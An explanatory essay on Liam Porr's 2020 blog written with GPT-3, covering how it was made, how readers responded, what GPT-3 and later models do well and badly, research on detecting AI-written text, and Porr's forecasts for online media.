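# Liam Porr on cheap AI-generated text: the lessons and warnings drawn from a GPT-3 blog

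## What did Liam Porr do, and where did Porr explain it?

In July 2020 Liam Porr, a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, started a self-help blog under the pen name Adolos and used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to write nearly all of it. The first post, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", reached first place on Hacker News, a technology forum where users vote on links. After about two weeks Porr ended the experiment and told readers how the posts were written. Technology sites reported the story in mid-August, and over the following year Porr discussed the blog, and what it might mean for people who write for a living, in more posts and several interviews.

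### GPT-3 and its private beta

A language model calculates how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far (strictly, each "token", which is a word or part of one). Software then picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. That was ten times as many as any earlier model of the same general design. Earlier systems usually needed extra training on thousands of examples of each new task, but GPT-3 could often infer the task from the text it was given. A user could type a few translated sentences followed by an untranslated one to get a translation, or the beginning of a blog post to get the rest.

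That opening text is the prompt. The prompt and its continuation together had to fit into 2,048 tokens, or very roughly 1,500 words, which is plenty for a short self-help article. Porr's method relied on the fact that the same prompt can produce a different article every time, because the software normally picks each word partly at random.

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own machines instead of letting people download it. On 11 June 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced an API, a service that lets a customer's program send the model a prompt and get back a completion. Only approved applicants could use it, in what OpenAI called a private beta. OpenAI chose an API partly because it would bring in money and most people could not afford to run models of this size. It also wanted to limit misuse. It had worried that people would use GPT-2, the previous model, for disinformation, and a company cannot take back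 a model it has released. With an API it could cut a customer off, and it promised to do so for harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

The announcement, as OpenAI updated it that September, also lists "intentional deception" among the grounds for ending access. It describes any application that allows "frictionless generation of large amounts of customizable text" as especially open to misuse. A blog that passes machine text off as a person's comes fairly close to both descriptions, so it's not surprising that Porr later wondered how OpenAI had reacted to the news.

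### How Porr made a post

Porr filled in OpenAI's application form but did not wait for an answer. According to Karen Hao, who interviewed Porr for MIT Technology Review (14 August 2020), Porr asked around among AI researchers at Berkeley and quickly found a PhD student who already had access and was willing to help. Porr estimated that "a couple of hours" passed between having the idea and the first post going viral.

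For each post, Porr wrote a headline modelled on posts that were already popular, then wrote an introduction and added a photo. The PhD student ran the headline and introduction through GPT-3, which produced several complete versions of the article. Porr chose one and pasted it into the blog, which ran on the newsletter platform Substack. Porr claimed to be able to produce five headlines and introductions in an hour. Porr picked self-help as the subject because the genre suited the model.

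In the successful post, for example, GPT-3 generated a line defining over-thinking as trying to come up with ideas that someone else has already worked out.

Accounts differ on how much Porr changed. Hao reported that every post was a direct copy-and-paste of one of GPT-3's outputs. The Verge's *A college student used GPT-3 to write fake blog posts* (2020) describes "very little editing". In a footnote to the post that disclosed the experiment, Porr wrote that the text stayed as unedited as possible, apart from occasional small corrections to errors that would have been obvious giveaways, such as a Bob Dylan quotation credited to Emerson and some simple grammatical mistakes. The footnote is the best evidence because Porr did the editing and the admission slightly weakens Porr's own claim. The corrections sound minor, but they removed errors that might have made a reader suspicious, so "direct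 copy-and-paste" is a little too strong.

The accounts also differ on a smaller point, how Porr got text from the model. Hao mentioned a short script that Porr wrote for the PhD student to run. Porr described sending prompts and adjusting the model's settings by hand, over messages, because the student would not share the API keys (the passwords to the service). Both can be true, since the student could have run Porr's script with whatever prompt and settings Porr sent that day.

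TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) raised a more serious doubt about whether a person had written more of the blog than Porr said. One paragraph in a post about getting past plateaus opens by mentioning the plateaus the writer has overcome since starting "this blog". GPT-3 had no information about where its text would appear or what Porr had published before, so TechTalks took the sentence as a sign of human manipulation, though it is weak evidence.

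That sort of phrase is very common on real blogs, so a model that continues a blog-like prompt with likely words could easily produce it, particularly if Porr's introduction had already mentioned the blog.

TechTalks made a stronger criticism when it pointed out that Porr had not disclosed the randomness setting, the length of the responses, or how much of each introduction Porr wrote. Porr also never said exactly how many outputs GPT-3 generated for each post; Hao reported only "several." The number matters because the best of thirty drafts is likely to be better than the best of three. Without these details, nobody could rerun the prompts and check whether GPT-3 reliably wrote at the level of the published posts.

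### The results

Porr reported that the blog drew more than 26,000 visitors in two weeks and about 60 subscribers, and that a post reached first place on Hacker News. The traffic and subscriber figures come only from Porr, but the Hacker News result was public, and TechTalks counted 198 points and 71 comments on the post.

TechTalks gives the period as one week and refers to views, whereas Porr referred to visitors. Two weeks fits the dates better, since TechTalks itself places the successful post in mid-July and Porr ended the blog on 3 August. The blog's archive page, Porr (2020), in *Nothing but Words*, shows that posts came quickly towards the end, with five between 26 July and 1 August, including "The reading habits of successful people" and "The link between exercise and productivity".

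Porr did not publish a breakdown of visitors by post, which would matter more than the exact total. TechTalks suspected that most visitors came during the hours when one post was at the top of Hacker News, and found that people on Twitter had hardly shared the others. That seems likely, since only 60 of the 26,000 visitors subscribed, or about one in 430, which suggests that most followed a link rather than returning to read more. The figures show that a post made this way could attract a large audience once, but they are much weaker evidence that the blog as a whole was popular.

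### Porr's statements, in order

Porr's first disclosure was indirect. On 3 August 2020, Porr published "What I would do with GPT-3 if I had no ethics" on the Adolos blog, with the subtitle "Sounds fishy...". The post, which Porr wrote without GPT-3, described the blog's real procedure as if it were hypothetical and explained the pen name. Subscribers who took the title at face value would have read a warning about something that might happen, though it had already been happening to them for two weeks.

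The plain account, "My GPT-3 Blog Got 26 Thousand Visitors in 2 Weeks", appeared on Porr's personal blog that same month. Porr said the aim was to persuade people that GPT-3 could change how they write. Most treated it as a novelty and would not believe this without proof, Porr argued, "So I made proof." Porr compared the blog with an earlier article by Manuel Araoz, who had surprised readers by revealing that GPT-3 wrote the text they had just read. Porr thought that article was interesting because of the revelation, whereas readers of the Adolos post had voted for the writing itself. It is debatable whether they voted for the writing or the topic. The post also mentions that a few Hacker News commenters had guessed the truth and been voted down, and it forecasts savings for media companies.

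The post's tone is cheerful and not very apologetic. Porr expected the trick to anger some people, and defended it by saying that the private beta existed so that outsiders could show OpenAI which uses to "encourage or look out for". The defence has some merit, because OpenAI had invited applicants to help it explore the technology's strengths and limits. But the invitation was for people OpenAI had approved, and Porr was not one of them. The post ends by asking Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for access, so that Porr could leave the "poor PhD student alone".

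Hao's article of 14 August brought the story to a much wider public and gave it a darker tone. Porr told Hao that the whole thing had been "super easy, actually, which was the scary part", and said of OpenAI, "It's possible that they're upset that I did this." Other outlets repeated both remarks and described the blog's purpose somewhat differently from Porr. *A college student used GPT-3 to write fake blog posts* presents it as an attempt to show that GPT-3 could fool people. That is compatible with Porr's own account, since fooling people was how Porr meant to prove the model useful. But readers who knew only the press coverage would have thought mainly of deception, rather than the labour-saving tool that Porr's post emphasised. TechTalks noted that all the headlines it looked at called the blog "fake", a word Porr had not used in the disclosure post.

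On 1 September Porr relaunched the Adolos site as *Nothing but Words*, a newsletter about uses of GPT-3. In the subtitle of the first post, Porr assured readers that a human had written it, "not GPT-3 (I promise)". The archive now also lists the July posts under Porr's real name.

A week later, on 8 September, the Guardian published an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" According to the newspaper's note, which Daily Kos reproduced, the Guardian wrote the prompts, Porr fed them to GPT-3, and the model produced eight outputs. Editors then spliced the best parts together. The Next Web (2020) objected that without the original outputs, nobody could judge how much of the result was the model's work.

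The op-ed led to Porr's next interview, with the journalists' trade paper Press Gazette. Tobitt (2020), in *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece*, quotes Porr on how GPT-3 works. Porr said the model learns from a general scrape of the internet which strings of words tend to occur together, so it has no opinion of its own; a prompt about liberal politics will probably lead to something about high taxes. This is a reasonable short explanation for journalists, and it corrects the word "robot" in the Guardian's headline, but it makes the process sound rather like looking up phrases in an index. GPT-3 calculates the next word from its parameters, so it can write sentences that appear nowhere on the internet.

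Porr's remaining posts that autumn moved away from machine-written articles. On the archive page, Porr lists a piece on automated marketing copy (8 September) and another on whether GPT-3 can replace a software developer, subtitled "Twitter hype is at it again" (15 September). On 4 October Porr turned to software that reads text, with a post about detecting the news of Osama bin Laden's death on Twitter before CNN had it. In the subtitle, Porr promises to explain "why text digestion is so much better than text generation", though the press had linked Porr's name to text generation only two months earlier. Two more posts followed in October, one on automated lawsuits and one on using technology to break a technology addiction.

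Porr made the last of these statements in 2021 on *The Edge*, the podcast of California magazine. Laura Smith, the magazine's deputy editor and a host of the podcast, drew on the conversation for an article about machine-made literature. Porr said that all of the Guardian piece's content came from GPT-3, "but not verbatim", because editors had combined several outputs. Porr added that the editors had found this no harder than working with a human writer. Porr predicted that "a lot of the creative spaces" would soon become automated, and that readers would come to expect more from human writers as a result.

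## Where did Porr say GPT-3 writes well, and where badly?

Porr wrote in the disclosure post that GPT-3 is great at "beautiful language that touches emotion" but not at strict logic or reasoning. For that reason, Porr chose self-help for the blog and thought publishers of factual material were "(probably) safe".

Porr treated bad reasoning and factual errors as one fault, but a writer can argue well from wrong facts or draw a silly conclusion from correct ones. Combining them did little harm in 2020, because GPT-3 was unreliable at both reasoning and facts. It causes more trouble now that AI can help with some of the hardest problems in mathematics and still get its references wrong.

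### Why self-help suited GPT-3

Self-help posts make few claims that a reader could check. On the blog's archive page, for example, Porr gives one July post the subtitle "True productivity comes from internal drive, not 'hacks'", which contains no figure to look up and no argument that fails if one step is wrong. TechTalks noticed that the posts mostly read like personal experience, which makes inconsistencies easier to hide and the claims hard to dispute. Porr had picked a subject that avoided the weakness he described, so the blog never really tested it.

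Porr admitted that the posts had "traces of illogic" and tended to stray off topic and repeat themselves. Porr thought "very minor editing" would make them decent. If an editor cut the irrelevant parts and wrote a conclusion, Porr said, people wouldn't "stand a chance of telling the difference".

Cutting would fix some of the faults, such as repetition and digressions, but not bad logic inside a sentence that the editor keeps. It also wouldn't have caught the Bob Dylan quotation that GPT-3 credited to Emerson. Porr must have recognised the line or looked it up to fix that, and an editor who has to check every quotation saves much less time than Porr's method implies.

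### A passage from the overthinking post

*A college student used GPT-3 to write fake blog posts* reproduces the popular post's definition of over-thinking, which is a good example of fluent text with little in it. The first of its two sentences defines over-thinking, or "OT", as hunting for ideas that other people have already worked out. According to the second, the results are usually "impractical, impossible, or even stupid".

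The passage's form is convincing and would look normal in a business book. It has a number ("Definition #2"), a capitalised term, an abbreviation that the second sentence uses correctly, and a list that builds to a mildly funny last word.

The content is much weaker. Most people use "overthinking" to mean dwelling on a problem too long to act, but GPT-3 defined it as something closer to reinventing the wheel. The second sentence also fits badly with the first. An idea someone else has already thought through is more likely to be workable than a brand-new one, so it's unclear why the result would be impossible or stupid. The passage also gives no evidence that this "usually" happens. Elsewhere the post asks how to get into the habit of creative thinking and answers that "the best way is to just do it!"

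A reader in a hurry can still find a sensible meaning here, something like "don't waste effort on solved problems", but the reader supplies most of that meaning.

### What Porr's account of the model explains

Porr explained to Tobitt that GPT-3 works from which strings of words go together. *A college student used GPT-3 to write fake blog posts* gives the example that "truck" and "alarm" are much more likely than "lucid" or "elvish" to follow "fire".

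Porr was right about the most important point, that the model learned from text alone. Much of style depends on which words usually go together, so GPT-3 could learn it very well. Amana Fontanella-Khan, the editor who commissioned the Guardian piece, told Tobitt that its drafts were sometimes conspiratorial, sometimes authoritative, and sometimes like someone "ranting in a Yelp review". But nothing in the training checked whether sentences were true. Emerson's name often appears beside uplifting quotations, which is probably why GPT-3 put it beside one of Dylan's.

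Porr's account leaves out chance, which helps explain why the eight Guardian drafts varied so much. More seriously, it leaves out the model's ability to generalise. Predicting text well sometimes requires working something out, since the most likely ending for a correct sum is the right answer. So Porr's account gives a good reason to expect mistakes from GPT-3, but it doesn't imply that later models of the same general kind would stay bad at logic.

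### What critics found in August 2020

Ben Dickson, who wrote the TechTalks article, read several of the blog's posts and thought the popular one was the best. Dickson noticed a lot of repetition in it and had to reread some sentences, but found it stayed on topic and could pass for the work of a non-professional writer. The others were visibly worse. The post about getting past plateaus begins with blogging, then turns to a friend's story about hurdles in Marines boot camp. Later, the narrator recalls their own time there, then moves on to the business world.

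GPT-3 probably confused the narrator with the person who enlisted, though the narrator may have served too. "Marines", "boot camp" and a first-person narrator fit together naturally, so only a reader who remembers who enlisted will notice the problem. Porr had chosen each post from several outputs, so the ones he rejected were presumably no better.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, both of New York University, looked for this sort of failure in the same month. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, they described everyday situations and had GPT-3 continue them. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a host needs to get a dining table through a narrow doorway, and GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw, which can't cut a standing door. GPT-3 also had a lawyer with stained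 suit trousers go to court in a bathing suit. When a narrator mentioned leaving clothes at the dry cleaner's and then asked where they were, GPT-3 answered, "I have a lot of clothes."

Marcus and Davis explained these failures much as Porr might have. GPT-3 learns "correlations between words, and nothing more", they wrote, and a phrase like "You are now dead" often follows a passage in which somebody can't smell a drink and swallows it anyway. Porr thought a writer could use the model on the right subjects, but Marcus and Davis came to the harsher conclusion that "you can never really trust what it says".

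OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access, so a colleague ran a fairly small number of prompts for them. The published examples are therefore better evidence that GPT-3 made such mistakes than of how often it made them. Some prompts also encourage the wrong answer, for example by describing the bathing suit as clean, stylish and expensive. GPT-3 got the juice question right when they rewrote it as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. Marcus and Davis gave this little weight because a user can't know in advance which wording will work, a fair objection that has held up better than the rest of their criticism.

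### The distinction applied to current models

Porr's claim about language holds more firmly now than it did in 2020. The claim about logic does not hold as a general rule, though Porr's accompanying warning about facts partly holds.

Mathematics is the clearest case. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent results: AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, an old conjecture about prime numbers, in the proof checker Lean. Stringing together phrases that sound like mathematics can't produce such a proof, because Lean rejects it if any step fails.

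Models have also become very good at exam-style physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts rechecked answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. They found that the benchmarks were at fault in 63% of the audited cases, for example because the reference solution was incorrect or the question was ambiguous. After these corrections, leading models come close to full marks. This result applies to well-posed questions with definite answers, which test something narrower than good judgment.

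*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a test that changes the laws of physics, which makes memorised text less helpful. In one invented world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. In 45 numerical predictions about that world and 60 about another, models never got the direction of change wrong. But their calculations often broke down when a problem moved into an unfamiliar domain, and they regularly missed their own mistakes on review. These failures were far less basic than GPT-3's trouble with grape juice.

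Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on easier reasoning, using 544 questions that people can answer without special knowledge. They built the set from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The old problem of answers depending on wording remains, but it is much milder. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and it has little bearing on whether a model can write a logical blog post.

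Factual errors have been more persistent, at least in the models that researchers tested in early 2026. *HalluHard* (2026) reports 299 incorrect references in GPT-5's answers to research questions, 256 in Claude Opus 4.5's and 166 in GPT-5.2's. These are counts, not error rates, and a model that cites more sources has more chances to be wrong, but the drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 suggests progress. Extra reasoning didn't always help, which is one reason to consider logic and factual accuracy separately. GPT-5's "thinking" version made fewer such errors, with 223, but DeepSeek's reasoning model made 433, compared with 331 for its ordinary chat model.

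The errors are also hard to spot. *IUQ* (2026) reports that models were less faithful to the facts, and more likely to mix true and fabricated claims in one answer, in a set made up mainly of biographies of lesser-known people than in a set about popular topics. A reader who recognises a few of the true claims will probably trust the rest, much as one or two correct quotations would have made the Emerson quotation look safe.

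A model can still make things up when it is given the source text. Porr called a similar use "text digestion" in an October 2020 subtitle and ranked it well above text generation. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave models long documents and asked about things that did not exist. With 32,000 tokens of text, or roughly 24,000 words, only 7 of 35 models invented answers less than 10% of the time, even at their best settings. At 200,000 tokens, none of the models tested did. But the best rate at the shorter length was 1.19%, so the choice of model matters a great deal. A careful user of the best models of late 2026 would probably see lower rates, because the test included old models such as Llama 3.1 and used trap questions, which make invented answers more likely.

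Judgments of beautiful language depend on who is reading. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three AI models imitated fifty acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. When the models worked only from a prompt with instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human text, but general readers leaned towards the AI text on quality. After the researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI text. The estimated chance of choosing it for quality was 58% for a trained writer and 70% for a general reader.

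Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report very similar results from 28 expert judges and the same fifty-author task. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted models, but preferred the AI text in 62% after fine-tuning. Because the studies overlap in design and authors, this is not really independent confirmation, but the judges' written reasons help in assessing Porr's claim. Lay judges mostly cared about flow, organisation and clarity, and often said a text was "easier to follow" or had moved them. Experts looked at narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and at whether these served the meaning.

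The lay judges preferred something close to Porr's "beautiful language that touches emotion." Trained readers have tended to find clichés and purple prose in the same kind of text, and Dickson's lukewarm review of the overthinking post suggests that they would have liked GPT-3's writing no better. The lay judges hardly agreed with one another about quality, so their preference was only an average across very different tastes. The models in the 2025 experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may need less fine-tuning to satisfy the experts.

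## Did the blog show that readers cannot tell AI writing from human writing?

The blog supports fairly well Porr's modest claim that almost nobody noticed GPT-3 had written it. It couldn't test his bolder claim, that people would have no chance of telling after light editing, because he left the text nearly unedited and never asked readers to tell machine writing from human writing. Researchers have since run that test many times, and the results depend heavily on who is reading.

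### Who noticed

In the disclosure post, Porr announced in capitals that only one person had noticed, then admitted a few paragraphs later that this was a lie. Only one person had written in to ask, but a few Hacker News commenters had also guessed, and other users had downvoted them. The thread has three or four such comments, depending on how jokes are counted. One commenter called the article the work of GPT-3 or "the human equivalent", which is closer to an insult than an identification, and another user replied that the remark "punches below the belt".

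Three or four correct guesses in 71 comments isn't many, but there is no matching count of how often commenters say AI wrote an article that a person wrote. Internet users already had a habit of calling each other bots. When GPT-3 was new, a Hacker News moderator who posts as dang recalled that people had long mocked comments by saying a Markov chain (a much simpler text generator) wrote them. Some of the correct guesses may therefore have been lucky.

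The press put the claim more strongly. Business Insider's *A fake blog written by AI shot to the top* (2020) said that people who thought the post was real had voted it to the top. Some commenters clearly did take the author for a person. One suspected that people who write such posts have only minor trouble with productivity, so "don't think about it" happens to work for them. Another restated the article's advice accurately and raised two objections to it. These comments are better evidence for Porr's claim than the vote count, though the disclosure post doesn't mention them.

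### What the votes and visits measured

In TechTalks, Dickson found that the 71 comments formed 22 threads, only one of which endorsed the article's points. In most of the others, users shared their own experiences of being unproductive. Some argued about the title, which Porr had written. Dickson concluded that the topic, not the article, had attracted people. There is some support for this in the discussion, where one user who gave detailed advice on managing tasks mentioned not having read the article yet. The 198 points may not show approval of the article either, since a user can vote for a post to keep a good discussion going. Dickson's count is a little harsh, though, because someone who argues with an article has at least taken it seriously.

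The visitor count is even weaker evidence about the writing, because people click before they read. One post probably drew most of the 26,000 visitors, so the figure mainly measures the appeal of one human-written headline. Dickson wanted to know how many visitors came back and how many left at once, but Porr did not publish those numbers. Dickson also found that many of the Twitter accounts sharing the post in mid-July were bots that repost whatever is popular on Hacker News.

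Dickson also argued that readers who said nothing weren't necessarily convinced. Readers who find mistakes in a well-known magazine may complain, but on a week-old anonymous blog they just close the page. Many of them had probably never heard of GPT-3, so they had no reason to suspect it.

Dickson's objections seriously weaken Porr's claim that people "enjoyed the writing so much" that they voted for it, but they do much less to weaken the claim that few people noticed it was AI-written. A reader who leaves because the writing is poor hasn't necessarily realized that a machine wrote it, and a reader who has never heard of GPT-3 almost certainly hasn't.

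After Porr's announcement, one user wondered whether Porr had personally written the overthinking article and was now crediting GPT-3 to watch the debate. Dickson would neither confirm nor reject such theories without rerunning the prompts, and Porr had left out the details needed to do that. The evidence for a hoax is thin, but a visitor who stopped reading after Porr's introduction would have read nothing by GPT-3.

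Porr's choice of the best output probably also helped the blog pass as human writing. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an experiment by Köbis and Mossink in which people's ability to detect AI work depended on whether someone had pre-selected it or it was chosen at random.

### What a controlled test adds

Porr's test had an advantage over most experiments because nobody had warned the readers that the text might be AI-generated. They came to the blog for their own reasons, as people usually do when they encounter AI text. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 recent studies, including one in which 21 people talked with a human or an AI. When the researchers told participants beforehand that their partner might be an AI, they identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% without the warning. The sample is tiny, but the gap is large enough to suggest that laboratory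 tests exaggerate how much people notice in daily life.

A natural test like Porr's can't separate readers who could not tell that a machine wrote the text from readers who never thought about it. In a controlled test, researchers mix machine texts with human ones, and each participant has to judge every text. If half the texts come from a machine, guessing gives 50% accuracy, which serves as a baseline. The researchers can also count false alarms, where a participant labels a human text as AI. Someone who calls everything AI will catch every machine text without being able to tell the difference, and only the false alarms reveal this. All the articles on Porr's blog came from GPT-3, so there were no false alarms to count.

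### Untrained readers

Brown and colleagues had already reported in 2020 that people had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from those written by humans. Later experiments had similar results. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes research in which untrained readers could not distinguish GPT-3's text from human writing, and training raised their accuracy only to about 55%. In six other experiments, 4,600 participants judged self-introductions and were right 50–52% of the time.

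People also use poor clues. *LLM or Human?* gives the example of readers who take personal pronouns as a sign of a human author. That assumption would have helped Porr, since self-help posts often use "I".

Most of the more recent studies in Ramos's review had similar results. Trainee teachers correctly classified 49.9% of school essays, and consumers 53.2% of restaurant reviews. Hungarian readers did better, correctly classifying 66% of stories in their own language. By Ramos's calculation, only two of 24 estimates for text were clearly above chance.

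That tally somewhat understates how well people can spot AI writing. Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of readers in each study, regardless of how many texts each reader judged, so a study with few readers could hardly ever count as clearly better than guessing. In one, two people who rate applications to a physical therapy course identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their result didn't count either.

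### Experienced readers

Those two raters are less unusual than they seem. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, collected non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications and had a model write a counterpart to each with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. They asked five people to judge whether a human or AI had written each of 60 articles, half of which were by humans. Four did little better than chance, but the fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. They then recruited four more people with similar experience, and all of them did well.

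The four inexperienced readers labelled 56.7% of the AI articles as AI, but they also labelled about 52% of the human articles as AI, so their labels barely distinguished the two. They still rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. The five experienced readers correctly labelled 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabelled about 4% of the human ones. Across all five batches, the experienced group's majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

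Inexperienced readers were suspicious of fancy words and a neutral tone, and they thought correct grammar suggested a human writer. Experienced readers knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed that journalists repeat "says", while models switch to "notes" or "explains".

Five people are enough to show that the skill exists, but not how common it is. It can also fail suddenly, as it did for one of the five, who relied too much on informality as a sign of a human writer. After doing well on the earlier articles, this participant caught only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. All the models in the study date from 2024, and the telltale words have probably changed since. The participants also knew they were looking for AI writing, unlike Porr's readers.

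The study does bear on Porr's claim about editing. Russell and colleagues had one batch of AI articles paraphrased and told o1-pro to make another sound more human, and the majority vote still identified every article as AI-generated. A model made those changes, so a good human editor might have more success. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) comes closer to testing that. The researchers warned some writers but not others about AI detection, expecting the warned writers to edit more carefully to sound human. Judges who saw one document from each group picked the warned writer's as the human one in 54% of 1,999 comparisons. The effect is small but probably real.

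So Porr's forecast about editing seems wrong for both untrained and experienced readers. Untrained readers perform so close to chance that the text hardly needs editing to fool them, and light editing is unlikely to fool experienced readers. Few people had seen much GPT-3 text in 2020, so almost everyone was untrained, and Porr's readers were about as easy to fool as readers could be.

### Detection software

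Russell and colleagues also ran their articles through detection programs. The table gives the share of AI articles that each method caught, first for ordinary GPT-4o output and then for output from o1-pro instructed to sound human.

| Method | GPT-4o, ordinary output | o1-pro, told to sound human |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experienced readers | 100% | 100% |
| Pangram (standard version) | 100% | 90% |
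| GPTZero | 100% | 46.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 23.3% |
| Binoculars (accuracy setting) | 100% | 6.7% |

Each figure is based on only 30 articles, but the differences in the last column are far too large to be due to chance. A program that works perfectly on careless users can be almost useless against people who try to hide their use of AI.

False accusations are the other danger. Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a 2023 test in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, all written without AI. Each of 89 essays was flagged by at least one detector. That figure overstates the problem because each essay had seven chances to be flagged, but all seven detectors wrongly flagged 18 essays.

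The best detection programs have improved since then. In July 2026 the EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, decided to label posts automatically by their Pangram score, after its moderators found the program "remarkably accurate". This is their impression from daily use, and they often can't know for certain who wrote a post.

### Hacker News since 2020

When someone asked early on about GPT-3 comments, the Hacker News moderator dang answered that the site's existing ban on bots covered them. He expected readers to examine comments more closely, which would be good for the site, but he also expected the bad effect of readers accusing each other of posting generated text.

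The Hacker News guidelines now explicitly ban generated or AI-edited comments, because the site "is for conversation between humans". AIToolly's *Hacker News Updates Guidelines* (2026) dates the rule to 11 March 2026. The site's moderator, dang, explained that the ban on editing was partly there to protect people, such as those worried about their English, who use ChatGPT to fix a comment's grammar and then get abuse for sounding like a machine.

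The rule would not have stopped Porr, because his article was on another site. In July 2026 the user levkk proposed a flag for AI-generated articles in an *Ask HN* post. The moderator dang replied that there was no rule about linked articles "yet", but planned to let users give suspected AI writing as a reason for flagging a post. The proposal received 1,102 points, more than five times as many as Porr's article.

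Attitudes have changed more than the rules. In 2020, the person who suspected GPT-3 was scolded. By 2026, according to dang in levkk's thread, readers had developed an "allergic" reaction to prose that sounds like a language model, and they gave it low status as soon as they noticed. An article that ChatGPT wrote about the creator economy had already been received more harshly than Porr's. *Content authored by ChatGPT front pages* recounts that the article reached the front page, but one reader remarked on its stilted, repetitive prose, another ran it through a detector, and the person who had posted it confessed. Other AI-written articles may have gone unnoticed, since people only hear about the ones that somebody catches.

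Readers have become more suspicious, but they still can't be certain which text is AI-generated. In another exchange, dang told a user whose posts the site had classified as AI-generated that it was "impossible to know for sure", but that the site had to rely on imperfect measures because there was so much of this text. Many users whose posts were classified this way turned out to have used a grammar checker or similar tool that they didn't think of as AI. The early prediction about accusations also came true. In the July thread, one user regretted spending time replying to a "clearly ai-written comment", and its poster denied using AI to write it.

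## What did Porr expect cheap text to do to online media and misinformation?

Porr expected GPT-3 to make writing cheaper, mainly by letting fewer people produce the same number of articles. In the disclosure post, Porr compared GPT-3 to the McCormick reaper, a nineteenth-century machine that let farmers harvest a crop with fewer workers. Porr thought the model's real value was as a tool for professional writers.

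### The BuzzFeed estimate

Porr did some "napkin math" on how much GPT-3 could save BuzzFeed, a website best known for lists and quizzes. BuzzFeed had 1,700 employees, and the jobs site Glassdoor listed an average base salary of $42,000 for a writer. Porr guessed that 400 of the employees were writers and that GPT-3 would make half of them 50% more productive. In that case 133 people could do the work of 200 (200 ÷ 1.5), and BuzzFeed would save 67 salaries, or about $2.8 million a year, which Porr rounded to $3 million.

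Porr called the 50% figure conservative because he had produced the self-help posts more than five times faster. A fivefold speed-up would let 40 writers do the work of 200, saving BuzzFeed $6.7 million. Savings grow much more slowly than productivity because BuzzFeed can't save more than the $8.4 million it pays those 200 people.

Porr's guess of 50% is more sensible than it looks, though he admitted he had never worked in media. Suppose a writer spends two-fifths of the day drafting and the rest on research, interviews and meetings. If GPT-3 makes the drafting five times faster and changes nothing else, the writer can do about 47% more work. The gain would be much smaller for a reporter who spends most of the day on the phone.

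The estimate leaves out the price of GPT-3 and the time editors would spend on its mistakes. It also leaves out employee benefits and other employment costs, which would make the saving larger. When Porr repeated the calculation for Smith in 2021, BuzzFeed had 700 writers instead of 400, yet the saving was still "upwards of $3 million". At the salary used in the original estimate, it should have been about $4.9 million. So the estimate gives only a rough idea of the scale.

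### More pages for the same readers

Porr openly assumed that BuzzFeed's revenue would stay the same if it published the same number of articles. A reader objected in the comments that if a company could produce five times as much for the same money, five times as many pages would compete for attention. Advertising rates were already low because people had too much to read. TechTalks found this convincing and added that mass production might even reduce revenue.

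The objection doesn't seem to apply to Porr's calculation, which kept the number of articles fixed. But BuzzFeed's rivals could use GPT-3 too. If ten equal sites shared a fixed audience in proportion to how much they published, each would get 10%. If one site published five times as much, its share would rise to 36%. If the other nine did so and it didn't, its share would fall to about 2%. If all ten did, each would still get 10%, but with a fifth as many readers per article.

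Real audiences don't divide so mechanically, but the example shows how a company could save 67 salaries and still end up poorer. Porr may have seen part of this. In the subtitle of a post on automated marketing copy, Porr offers readers "a huge advantage by being a first adopter", and that kind of advantage shrinks as others catch up.

The same reader said that buying a book is partly a way to pay a person for their labour, and saw no reason to pay for text whose only human input was five minutes on a headline and introduction. That is a problem for anyone selling books or subscriptions, but less so for free sites funded by advertising, where most cheap text has ended up.

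### The "fast and lean" company

Porr doubted that BuzzFeed would ever make its writers use GPT-3, because they might take offence or find that it restricted their style. Porr expected the change to come from new, "fast and lean" companies with a few writers who were experts at getting what they wanted from the model. Porr compared BuzzFeed to a 2006 Chevy Suburban and the newcomer to a 2020 Tesla, since nobody can convert one into the other. TechTalks partly agreed, because many online articles were already rewrites of other articles, produced to rank well in search engines.

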